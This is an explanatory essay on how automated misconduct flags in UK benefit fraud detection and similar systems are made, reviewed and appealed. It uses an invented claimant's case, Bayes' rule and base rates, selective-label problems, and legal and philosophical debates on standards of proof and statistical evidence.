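# Appeals and second review when an automated system accuses someone of misconduct

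## How an automated accusation is made, checked and appealed

Many organisations use software to look for misconduct. Benefit offices compare claims with travel and bank records, social media companies scan posts for banned speech, universities run essays through programs that estimate whether a machine wrote them, and police forces match faces from camera footage against stored photographs. A *flag* is the system's output when it picks out a person, an account or an item as a suspected case. A *sanction* is what the organisation then does to the person, such as suspending a payment, demanding money back, closing an account or making an arrest. Some flags are wrong, and whether anybody finds the mistake and undoes the sanction against an innocent person depends heavily on how the organisation has arranged its checks and appeals.

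An invented case shows the stages. Joan is a self-employed piano teacher in Leeds who receives a benefit that only UK residents may claim. In March she checked in online for a flight to Málaga to see her sister. Her son fell ill that night, so she stayed at home, and she never checked in for the flight back. In August the benefit office stops her payments because it believes she has moved to Spain. The case follows a simplified British procedure, with a scoring model added because many detection systems have one.

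### From a record to a flag

Officials choose which records to compare with the list of claimants before anyone has heard of Joan. People at airlines or banks have already decided what those records contain. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explained in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that the Home Office's travel data come mainly from passenger details that carriers submit before a journey. The data therefore include people who missed the flight or changed their plans. Border control records cannot show who actually left, because the UK does not currently collect them for departures. As a result, Joan's file shows a departure she never made and no return.

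Bank records can cause other errors. The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP's) *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) sets out a scheme in which banks search their own accounts for signs of ineligibility, such as a run of dates on which the holder used the account outside the UK. The account may be joint or belong to a relative who manages the claimant's money, so DWP has to check that the holder is the claimant. Nobody looks at individuals at this stage, so officials can catch only errors that affect whole classes of records, for instance by leaving out a route on which the data are poor.

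Investigators could also ask the accused person whether the record is correct. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a mortgage applicant whom a bank turns down because of a wrong debt figure. They argue that the best way to find such an error is to confirm the record with the person it describes. Fraud investigators have a reason not to ask, because asking would also warn someone who is guilty.

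Software next turns the record into a *score*, an estimate of the probability that the claimant lives abroad. Joan's is 0.83. The missing return flight and the lack of any employer's payroll record both raise it. A *threshold* then converts the score into a yes or a no. Managers at her office set it at 0.70 based on totals, without looking at Joan's case.

Raising the threshold produces fewer *false positives* (flags on innocent people) but more *false negatives* (guilty people whom the system misses). Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the choice of threshold as an ethical decision, because whoever sets it accepts that some decisions will be wrong. An imbalance between the two errors may be appropriate, as when criminal courts let some guilty people go to spare innocent ones. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent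 Problem* (2026) raises the possibility that a decision-maker prefers one error for reasons of its own, or has not bothered to reduce it, and treats a marked imbalance as grounds for demanding a justification.

Freiesleben and colleagues also give definitions that show where each mistake gets in. Let y be 1 if Joan really lives abroad and 0 if she does not. Let x stand for the true facts that the system tries to measure and x̃ for the facts in her file. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those facts lives abroad, p̂ the model's estimate, and τ the threshold. Then:

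- the *normatively correct* decision, by the office's own aim, is to flag her if y = 1;
- the *epistemically correct* decision, the best that these facts allow, is to flag her if p(x) > τ;
- the *actual* decision is to flag her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Joan's flag is wrong because her file, x̃, differs from the facts, x. Another claimant might have an accurate file but be wrongly flagged by a bad model. Even with an accurate file and a perfect model, an innocent person can be flagged, because among a hundred people whose true probability of living abroad is 0.83, about seventeen live in the UK. Better software will not help those seventeen unless it also uses new facts about them.

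Three figures describe a flagging system as a whole. The *base rate* is the share of all the people screened who are guilty. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, and *precision* is the share of flags that are correct. When misconduct is rare, a system can have low precision despite a low false positive rate, which is easily mistaken for high precision. DWP accordingly tells its staff not to assume wrongdoing because of a bank's report, and not to make any decision about entitlement automatically from the report alone.

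### The human check

A caseworker now opens the file. This is a *second review*, meaning any human examination of a case after the machine has flagged it, whether before or after a sanction. The caseworker sees the flag, the March departure, Joan's claim form and the result of a payroll search. When HMRC, the UK tax authority, first tested travel data on Child Benefit claims, experienced staff ran the same kind of search. According to the National Audit Office, this took some judgement because staff had to allow for gaps in pay, occupational pensions, possible foreign employers and company directors. The search would help an employee with a phantom departure, but it doesn't help Joan because she is self-employed and payroll records leave out the self-employed.

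DWP requires its staff to weigh all the relevant information they hold before they suspend a payment, including whether the claimant has reported any travel. Joan reported none because she had not travelled, so to the caseworker her case looks the same as that of someone who has moved to Spain without reporting it. The check can catch an error that the office's other records contradict, but they don't contradict the error in Joan's case.

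A reviewer may fail to use evidence even when it is on the screen. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Rubber-stamping* means confirming a flag without making a judgment that could have led to a different result. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, classes a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the draft as requiring a reviewer who has real authority, understands the output and has the power to override it.

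A diligent caseworker with full authority could still get Joan's case wrong if the review lacks *independence*. Independence is the degree to which a reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the machine or an earlier reviewer. Anyone who works from the same false departure will tend to reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Notice and sanction

The office can suspend payments when it opens its enquiry, write to the claimant and keep paying until it has an answer, or end the award outright. Joan's office suspends her payments at once and sends a letter. She is the first person in the process who knows that she never boarded the plane, so the letter's wording matters. She can answer a specific claim such as "our records show that you left the UK on 3 March", but can do very little with "we have doubts about your residence".

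DWP promises to tell the claimants it contacts what information prompted the contact, but it does not promise to tell people each time a bank reports them. In *Benefits and banks*, an August 2026 article for the Child Poverty Action Group, Ruby Sullivan concludes that a claimant whose flag leads to no action will probably never hear of it. She also points out that the underlying Act does not require the department to make further enquiries before taking action.

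The letter asks Joan to show that she lives in Britain. This puts the *burden of proof* on her, so she loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how probable guilt must be before the office may impose a given sanction. If the letter goes to an old address and Joan never replies, the office ends her award, as HMRC did with claimants who failed to respond. This is a *default decision*, a ruling for one side because the other supplied no evidence. Nobody has found that Joan lives in Spain, but a count of stopped awards does not distinguish her case from those in which the office found that the claimant lived abroad.

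### Inside and outside appeals

Joan cannot appeal against the suspension itself. According to Sullivan, claimants like her can try to negotiate, pleading hardship if it applies, or seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether an authority acted lawfully. She can use the ordinary appeal routes once the office decides she is not entitled to the benefit.

An *appeal* is any second review that happens because the accused person asks for it. British officials use the word more narrowly. In the government's guide *How to appeal against a decision made by HM Revenue and Customs*, it means applying for an independent ruling on whether the decision was correct. An internal appeal, which they call mandatory reconsideration, comes first. *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)* explains that someone looks at the whole claim again and that the award may stop, stay the same,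 go up or go down. A claimant who still has an award therefore takes a risk by asking. Joan can request written reasons and send in whatever evidence she has: invoices to her pupils' parents, her son's appointment letter from the doctor, a note from the airline that she did not board. The reviewer can catch the error, provided Joan has worked out what it is, but works for the organisation that made the error and starts from that organisation's file.

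If that fails, Joan has a month to appeal to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal. The government's guide *Appeal a benefit decision* describes the tribunal as independent of government. It charges nothing, takes evidence from the claimant and listens to both sides. The tribunal also receives the office's case. According to Redditch Borough Council's *When you appeal*, that council sends a summary of the facts, the relevant law, and copies of documents such as application forms and telephone records, and the claimant gets a copy of the whole submission. Such a copy may give Joan her first look at the record against her.

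According to *Appeal a benefit decision*, the Upper Tribunal, which sits above this one, hears only complaints of legal error, such as the judges' failure to give proper reasons or to back up their decision with facts. The first tribunal is therefore usually the last body to consider whether Joan got on the plane.

If she wins, her case counts toward the *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that are overturned. A wrongly accused claimant who gave up after the first letter doesn't count toward it. Claimants who really did move to Spain but weren't flagged won't appeal either, so appeals can reveal false positives but not false negatives.

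### Explanation, recourse and contestability

If the office wants to treat Joan fairly, it could give her more than a bare letter. It could offer an *explanation* of why the system flagged her. It could offer *recourse*, which is advice on what to change about herself to get a different result. Or it could offer *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge the decision and have it corrected if it is wrong. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes the decision is right, whereas contestability starts from the possibility that it is wrong. Recourse makes sense for a loan applicant with heavy debts, who can pay some off and apply again. It would not help Joan, because the advice would be to move back to Britain, where she already lives.

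Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns the future and assumes cooperation, while contestability concerns a past decision and is adversarial, because the organisation may not want anyone to find its error.

Explaining an automated decision may not help a person contest it, though researchers often recommend explanations for that purpose. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) objects that a person told "your risk score was 0.73" still cannot verify the score or produce counter-evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues make a more technical case about counterfactual explanations, a popular kind that describes a small change to the record that would have changed the outcome. Joan's might read, "With a payroll record, you would not have been flagged." She could fairly reply that piano teachers without payroll records live in Britain too. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a disagreement,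 even when the person's intuition is sound, shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases resembling hers. Most models do, and her own flag could still be right.

Huang and Grote are a little more hopeful. Joan would see immediately what had gone wrong if the office sent her a different counterfactual: "with no departure on 3 March, you would have had no flag". But many counterfactuals are true at once, and the office chooses which to send. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker's help.

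Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would oblige the office to reverse its decision. The simplest is evidence that the data was wrong. If Joan proves her true travel history and the same model, run on the corrected file, does not flag her, the office cannot defend its decision without rejecting its own model.

Another is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and different choices could have produced a different model that performs just as well. If they train ten models, and seven flag a claimant while three do not, then either the seven or the three have given an answer the facts don't warrant. The estimated chance that the decision is epistemically incorrect is therefore at least 30 per cent. The proof assumes that the data are accurate and that there is no good reason to favour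 the model in use. Comparing models would not help Joan much, because all ten would use the same record of a departure that never happened.

The strongest evidence comes from outside the system's inputs, and the paper calls it *overruling evidence*. A student whom a professor accuses of cheating can bring drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. Joan has her invoices, which bear on where she actually lives, not just on what her file suggested. But the accused person has to find such evidence and explain why it matters. It helps to distinguish, as Huang and Grote do, between evidence sufficient to trigger a review and evidence sufficient to overturn the decision. Joan's signed statement that she never flew might reasonably be enough to trigger a review, while overturning the decision would require the airline's note.

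All this assumes that the office wants the right answer and will change its decision when shown it. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that many real disputes don't meet this assumption, and they leave aside objections to the rules themselves, such as a complaint that the threshold is too low. Australia's official AI ethics principles are broader on paper. They call for a process to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm, according to the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit (2021).

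Good evidence can also fail when the procedure for challenging an accusation doesn't work. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge breaks down. The person may get no reason for the accusation, or a reason without the evidence needed to test it, or the evidence but nowhere to take it. There may be an appeal but no standard for deciding it. Or the person may win without getting the record corrected. This would happen to Joan if the tribunal found for her but the false departure stayed on file, where next year's match could use it.

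### Why accusations differ from other refusals

Joan's office alleges that she did something and hid it, whereas a bank that turns down a loan makes a forecast about the applicant. The allegation carries blame even if the money at stake is small. It also leaves recourse with little to offer, because nobody can change their past behaviour. Some philosophers hold that blame puts extra demands on the evidence. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare a policing algorithm built on historical crime data with cameras that record offences as they happen. They ask whether each would still provide good evidence in a world without the relevant injustices. They conclude that the cameras would but the algorithm would not, and that this makes it more problematic to use the algorithm's output to punish.

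An accusation can also spread from one office to another. If bank data indicate that one benefit was paid wrongly, DWP may use the data with its other information to reassess another benefit, and it may notify the local council that pays Housing Benefit. Sullivan notes that once the department has established an overpayment, it has new powers to take the money directly from the person's bank account and, in some circumstances, to ask a court for a driving ban. If the first office corrects its mistake, the correction is of limited use to Joan until everyone who acted on the mistake receives it.

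Finally, the accuser holds most of the evidence. The office has the travel record, the score and the threshold. Sullivan reports that the government does not intend to publish the exact signs that banks must look for in the bank-data scheme. Joan knows where she has been since March and has the invoices to show it, but she cannot tell which of her papers matter until she knows what the office has seen. British law lets her request a copy of the personal data the office holds on her, but she must first suspect that the file contains something worth asking for.

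## What a flag proves when misconduct is rare

Joan's benefit office can work out how often flags like hers are right before anyone opens her file. It needs the base rate, the false positive rate and the *hit rate*, which is the share of guilty people whom the system flags. The calculation is short, but people often get it wrong, and the three numbers are harder to obtain than they seem.

### The calculation

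Suppose a company screens one million accounts for fraud and 0.5% of the holders are guilty. Its system flags 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. Then:

- 5,000 holders are guilty, and the system flags 4,500 of them;
- 995,000 holders are innocent, and the system flags 9,950 of them.

That makes 14,450 flags, of which 4,500 are correct, so precision is about 31%. More than two in three flagged holders have done nothing wrong, even though the system clears 99% of innocent people.

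Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer in a general form. Write G for guilty, I for innocent and F for a flag, and let P(G | F) be the probability of guilt given a flag. The share of people who are both guilty and flagged is the same whichever fact comes first:

P(F) × P(G | F) = P(G) × P(F | G)

The same goes for innocent people:

P(F) × P(I | F) = P(I) × P(F | I)

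Divide one equation by the other and P(F) cancels:

P(G | F) / P(I | F) = [P(G) / P(I)] × [P(F | G) / P(F | I)]

The left side is the odds of guilt after the flag. The right side is the odds before it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) recommends this form for medical studies because it requires only one multiplication. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 199 and the likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 199, a 31% probability of guilt. The flag is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of guilt about sixtyfold, but that probability was only 0.5% before the flag.

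This is how precision changes if the hit rate stays at 90%:

| Base rate | 5% of innocent people flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |

When misconduct is rare, cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises precision, the share of flags that are correct, about as much as a base rate ten times higher would. Catching more of the guilty hardly raises it. Even if the system in the example caught everyone guilty, its precision would only reach 33%.

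### Reading "99% accurate" as "99% likely guilty"

The company could truthfully call its system 99% accurate, since it gives the right answer for 4,500 guilty holders and 985,050 innocent ones, or 98.96% of the million. But a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.5% of them. *Fighting Accounting Fraud Through Forensic Data Analytics* (2018) describes the same problem with company accounts, where fraud is so rare that a method can have excellent average accuracy and still be useless for finding it.

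In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that an efficient test for diagnosing patients must produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The company's system doesn't meet that standard, because it makes 10,450 mistakes, while flagging nobody would result in 5,000. The company may still want the system if it thinks a missed fraud is much worse than a false flag.

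*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen noticed their colleagues confusing the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. The study itself found that people confused the two even when they had supplied the base rates themselves.

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe an experienced American prosecutor who reasoned that if the culprit and the defendant shared a blood type found in 10% of the population, the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. They named this the *prosecutor's fallacy*. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that if all lawyers and one in ten people overall own a briefcase, any man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. The correct calculation starts from the other evidence. If that evidence makes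 guilt 20% likely, the odds are 1 to 4. The blood match multiplies those odds by ten, which makes guilt 71% likely. A professor makes the prosecutor's mistake by concluding that a flagged student is 99% likely to have cheated because the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest students.

The wording of the statistic affects how people interpret it. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair in the robber's ski mask. Half of them read that there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, and 16 of those 72 put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Only three of them answered 98%, but twelve gave the match no weight, compared with six in the first group. Ignoring the match is also a mistake, because police had caught this suspect near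 the shop and most of the 20,000 were never suspects. An office that tells its caseworkers "two in three people with this flag are innocent" will probably mislead them less than one that says "99% accurate", though they may stop taking flags seriously.

Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent this problem. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, showed 28 radiologists the base rate of breast cancer, the hit rate and false positive rate of an imaginary detection program, and the program's verdict on a mammogram they could not see. The radiologists' estimates of the probability of cancer were on average 30 percentage points too high, and did not differ significantly between base rates of 0.5% and 5%. Ignoring the base rate doesn't fully explain the error, because they also overestimated the probability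 when the program had cleared the mammogram, even if the figures on the screen implied that it never missed a cancer. The task was artificial, since radiologists normally see the image and decide whether to recall the patient, but it resembles the position of an official who sees a flag before opening the file.

### What breaks the simple calculation

The one-million example has one population, one round of screening and three known numbers. Few real systems are so tidy.

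Base rates differ between groups. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpays 21 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, but only 2 in 100 State Pension claims. These figures include honest mistakes by claimants and officials, so the base rates of fraud are lower. If the company's system looked for overpayments in both benefits, its flags would be right 96% of the time for Universal Credit and 65% of the time for pensions. A single precision figure for both benefits would overstate how often the flags on pension claims are right.

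Error rates can also differ between groups. DWP uses a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments to new Universal Credit claimants. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares claimants aged 55 to 65 with those aged 35 to 44. The older group was 2.8 times as likely to be flagged, but a flag on an older claimant was only 0.58 times as likely to end in a refusal, so older claimants were more than 2.8 times as likely to get a flag that staff then dismissed. Foreign nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged. Because flags on the two groups were about equally reliable, foreign nationals were also more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and comparing only the share of flags that were correct would have missed this disparity. DWP decided to retrain the model.

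A pilot can overstate how often a tool's flags are right if misconduct is unusually common among the people it covers. DWP introduced a scoring tool for Housing Benefit, which helps with rent, after a pilot in which 64% of the claims flagged were in fact wrong. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that the figure was 37%, 34% and 37% in the next three years. The figures came from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that had obtained them from the department.

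Neither gives a reason for the drop. If the tool was equally good both times, a riskier pilot population would explain it, with the odds that a claim was wrong about three times as high in the pilot. Staff may also have checked more carefully in the pilot, or looked only at the highest scores. Even the lower figures may overstate how often the flags were correct. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2021), its guidance to the councils that did the reviews, let them count a review as successful if the claimant didn't reply and lost the benefit. These default decisions went into the statistics as correct flags.

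The councils also received a new risk score every month for every live claim, including those of people they had already reviewed. Repeated screening like this can make a past flag weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose that the company screens the same million accounts every month for a year without taking any action, and that its system's mistakes are random each time. Each month, 31% of the flags are correct. But by the end of the year, about 113,000 innocent account holders and nearly all of the 5,000 guilty ones have been flagged at least once, so only 4% of the people flagged are guilty.

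This happens because the guilty are flagged repeatedly, while most innocent people who are flagged have just one flag. A single flag among twelve results would then point strongly to innocence, so an office that keeps the flags and throws away the clean results is discarding evidence in the person's favour. But mistakes aren't always random. If they come from lasting circumstances, such as Joan's lack of a payroll record, the system may flag the same 9,950 innocent people every month, and twelve flags prove no more than one.

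A second system's flag adds little evidence if that system tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Its likelihood ratio has to be calculated among people the first system has already flagged. If the second system is as good as the company's and makes its mistakes independently, its flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 90 again, and precision rises from 31% to 98%. But suppose both systems use the same faulty records, and the second flags 95% of the guilty people on the first system's list and 80% of the innocent ones. Then 4,275 guilty and 7,960 innocent people have two flags each, and precision rises only to 35%. A human reviewer who relies on those records may add just as little.

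A jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, and the Court of Appeal later quashed the conviction. Her case is the best-known British example of multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent. The jury had heard that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million, calculated by squaring the chance of one. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy*, an online article, objects that siblings share genes and a home, so a second cot death is more likely after a first. According to the article, the larger error was to treat the result as the probability that Clark was innocent, without considering how rare it is for a mother to kill two babies.

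The hit rate and false positive rate come from investigated cases, since somebody has to investigate a case to find out whether the person is guilty. Investigators rarely choose these cases at random, which creates a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links it to what medical researchers have long called verification bias, which arises when only selected patients have the definitive test.

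Suppose the company's investigators check the 2,000 worst-looking flags and find 1,200 guilty holders. The company can truthfully report that 60% of the flags it investigated were right, but only about 27% of the other 12,450 flagged holders are guilty. Because nobody investigated an unflagged account, every known fraudster has a flag, which makes the hit rate look like 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail. People whom a judge keeps in jail have no chance to show that they would not have reoffended, so accuracy figures based on those released may be too high.

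Fraud detection can have the opposite gap. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems in which the true label eventually emerges for cases the model passes, but never for cases it classes as fraud. A bank that blocks a card payment may never learn whether the payment was genuine. If it then records its own flags as confirmed frauds, measured precision will be 100% however many of those flags were wrong, and training the next model on those records will build the old mistakes into it.

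### Estimating the errors from a random sample

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by picking both flagged and unflagged cases at random and investigating them all to the same standard. The investigators should not know which cases were flagged.

Suppose the company samples 400 of its 14,450 flagged accounts and finds 125 guilty holders. It estimates precision at 31%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. It also samples 2,000 of the 985,550 unflagged accounts and finds one guilty holder. Scaling up both samples gives about 4,500 guilty people flagged and 500 missed, for an estimated hit rate of 90%. The hit rate estimate is very rough, because one case in 2,000 is consistent with anything from a dozen missed fraudsters to about 2,700. The true hit rate could therefore be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%.

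The false positive rate stays close to 1% whatever the exact number of fraudsters, because a few thousand fraudsters make little difference to a total of nearly a million innocent people. An organisation can therefore estimate how many people it wrongly accuses by checking only a few hundred flagged cases, but it needs a far bigger sample to estimate how many guilty people it misses.

DWP already does something like this to estimate base rates. For its 2026 figures, a specialist team reviewed a random sample of 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, and normally interviewed the claimant. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that investigation figures can't be used to estimate base rates because they cover only cases that someone has identified and selected for action.

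Random selection does not improve the investigations, however. DWP classes an overpayment as fraud if it suspects intent, a much lower bar than a criminal court's. It also generally counts a case as fraud when the claimant stops cooperating after the first contact. It recently began removing this assumed fraud when such claimants return to Universal Credit and supply the missing evidence, which cut its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024–25 by £130 million. A base rate that counts non-cooperation as fraud will be too high, and so will any precision figure calculated from it.

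The annual sample leaves out advances, so DWP tests the advances model separately. It sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, mixed with high-risk ones, and does not tell them the rating or that the model made the referral. This is a good design because staff have no machine verdict to follow. In 2024–25, fraud was 2.9 times as common among requests the model rated high risk as in the random sample.

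DWP says that it combines the high-risk and low-risk samples "in equal proportions". If that means half and half, the mixed sample contains far more high-risk cases than an ordinary day's requests, and without a correction the ratio could not exceed 2, except by chance. The reported ratio is higher, so analysts must have either reweighted the sample or taken the same fraction of each group, but DWP does not explain which. The model's precision also depends on how common fraud is. A model that does 2.9 times better than random selection is right about 3% of the time if 1% of requests in the random sample are fraudulent, and 58% of the time if 20% are.

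### Does targeted screening solve the problem?

Defenders of these systems can object that the one-million example is unfair because sensible investigators don't screen everybody. They concentrate on groups where misconduct is common, and the higher base rate makes each flag more reliable.

Screening only a higher-risk group can reduce false flags. Suppose half of the company's guilty account holders are among 50,000 recently opened accounts, making the base rate there 5%. If the company screens only those accounts and the error rates stay the same, the number of innocent people flagged falls from 9,950 to 475. The company also gets 2,250 correct flags, so 83% of its flags are correct. But it never screens the other 2,500 guilty holders.

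But the error rates may not stay the same. If the model already treats a new account as a sign of fraud, it will flag innocent people with new accounts more often than other innocent people. If it flags 10% of them, there will be 4,750 false flags and precision will return to 32%. Targeting new accounts doesn't improve precision in this case because the score already used account age, a problem similar to that of the two systems with the same faulty records.

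The company also has to know that fraud is more common among new accounts. If it knows this only from past investigations, and investigators have always concentrated on new accounts, then most known fraudsters will have new accounts even if fraud is just as common among older ones. Investigating a random sample of both new and older accounts would show whether the difference is real.

DWP's more practical argument for its advances model is that it would otherwise have to demand evidence from every claimant before paying. That is a fair reason to use a model to choose whom to check, but neither this argument nor the money a scheme saves makes a flag good evidence against the person. According to The Guardian, the Housing Benefit reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021–22, when 66% of the flagged claims were correct.

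## Who must prove the accusation, and how strongly

A company whose flags are right 31% of the time must decide what to do to the people it has flagged, and that decision depends on who carries the burden of proof and how high the standard is. English criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution and require the jury to be sure. Civil courts usually put it on whoever brings the claim, and require only that the claim be more likely true than not.

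Under the civil standard, who has the burden of proof matters in theory only when the evidence is exactly balanced. If Joan's benefit office has to prove that she lives in Spain, it wins when the probability that she does is above 50%. If Joan has to prove that she lives in Leeds, the office also wins at exactly 50%. In practice the burden matters much more, because an official who expects Joan to disprove the flag will tend to treat it as established until she does, even when such flags are right only 31% of the time.

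### Weighing the two mistakes

The usual way to derive a standard of proof comes from decision theory, and the lawyer John Kaplan applied it to trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Let p be the probability that the person is guilty, Cw the cost of punishing an innocent person and Cm the cost of missing a guilty one. Punishing the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw, and letting them go has an expected cost of p × Cm. Punishment is the better choice when

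(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of acting against an innocent person, relative to missing a guilty one | Guilt must be more probable than |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 17% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 2.3 times | 70% |
| Ten times | 91% |
| A hundred times | 99% |

The civil standard fits a dispute in which the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The ten-to-one ratio echoes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The managers who set Joan's threshold at 0.70 may never have thought about ratios, but if they punish people on the score alone, they are treating a wrongful punishment as only 2.3 times as bad as a missed fraud. At a ratio of ten to one, Joan's score of 0.83 would be too low to justify stopping her benefit, even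 if it were a perfectly accurate probability.

The same flag can justify one action but not another. Asking an innocent account holder for an explanation takes up an hour of that person's time and causes some worry. If this is a fifth as bad as leaving a guilty holder unexamined, the company should ask whenever the chance of guilt is above 17%, so a flag with 31% precision is enough. Closing the account on the same flag would make sense only if closing an innocent person's account were less than half as bad as missing a fraud.

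To raise the probability of guilt from 31% to 91%, the company needs more evidence. After the flag, the odds of guilt are 4,500 to 9,950, and they have to reach ten to one. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the enquiry must therefore find evidence that is at least 22 times as likely to appear if the holder is guilty as if the holder is innocent.

Suspending payments during an enquiry is more serious than asking a question but less serious than imposing a punishment. An office that repays the money a month later may consider the cost small, but a claimant with no savings may have missed the rent by then. The office estimates Cw, the cost to the accused person, but does not bear it.

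### Kaplow's objection

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that this derivation leaves out most of what a standard of proof is for. The formula minimises the harm from mistakes about people already accused, but the standard also affects how people behave before anyone accuses them. A lower standard leads to more punishment of the guilty, which deters some fraud, but also of the innocent, which can *chill* lawful conduct. For example, a self-employed claimant might stop visiting her sister abroad, or never claim at all. Kaplow would set the standard by weighing these effects against each other, so the best standard need not match any fixed probability of guilt.

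The two approaches can give very different results for the million-account company. If every flag led to a closed account, fraudsters would face a 90% chance of losing theirs and have a strong reason to stop, while honest customers would face a 1% chance, which might not drive many of them away. Yet 69% of the people punished would be innocent. If the policy then deterred most of the fraud, the base rate would fall and an even larger share of the people punished would be innocent. The policy would therefore become harder to justify under the formula as it deterred more fraud.

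This is a serious objection, but with monthly screening and random mistakes, an honest customer's 1% chance of being flagged becomes about an 11% chance of at least one flag in a year. The company would also need to know how many frauds the policy deters and how many honest people it drives away, and few organisations have measured either. Many people also think it is wrong to punish someone who is probably innocent, whatever the effect on others. Kaplow's argument is more useful for designing a scheme, including how many people to screen and how heavy the penalties should be, than for deciding whether Joan loses her benefit.

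### Is a high probability enough?

Even if a system gets past 91%, some philosophers think that punishing people on its output could be wrong because of the kind of evidence it provides.

L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets and no witness saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, which meets the civil standard, but most people think the spectator should win. Otherwise the organisers could sue all thousand spectators in turn and collect a second payment from the 499 who paid. Cohen concluded that legal proof depends on how well the evidence has eliminated other explanations, not on ordinary mathematical probability.

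David Kaye replied in *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories* (1979) that ordinary probability can handle the case. If the organisers bring no evidence about this particular man, a court can count that against them and put the probability that he gatecrashed below 50%. This seems right for a benefit office that could have telephoned Joan's pupils and didn't. It works less well when there was no more evidence to find. If 990 of the thousand spectators had gatecrashed, many people would still hesitate to find against him, even though a small deduction for missing evidence would leave the probability well above 50%.

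In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a court needs *individualised* evidence before it finds against anyone, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. In one of her examples, a taxi forces a driver off the road in a town where one company, Red Cab, runs most of the taxis. A witness's testimony that the taxi was red would be individualised because the taxi's colour helped to cause it, but Red Cab's share of the taxis would not, because it would be the same whichever company's driver was responsible. Critics answer that a causal connection doesn't make evidence accurate. A witness who glimpsed the taxi in the dark might be wrong more often than a guess based on Red Cab's share, so a court that insisted on the witness would make more mistakes.

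David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is *sensitive* if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. The count at the rodeo isn't sensitive, because the organisers would have the same figures against the spectator if he had paid. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher don't think courts should accept more mistakes for the sake of sensitivity itself. They think it matters because of incentives, since a spectator gains nothing by paying if the organisers can win against anyone in the seats.

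Michael Blome-Tillmann objected in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) that the sensitivity test rules out too much. Whenever a court convicts an innocent person, the evidence existed even though the accusation was false, so the test implies that every wrongful conviction rested on improper evidence. Yet it seems obvious that a court can do everything properly and still reach the wrong verdict. A defender of the test can reply that sensitivity should be judged by what would normally have happened, but then somebody has to decide what counts as normal.

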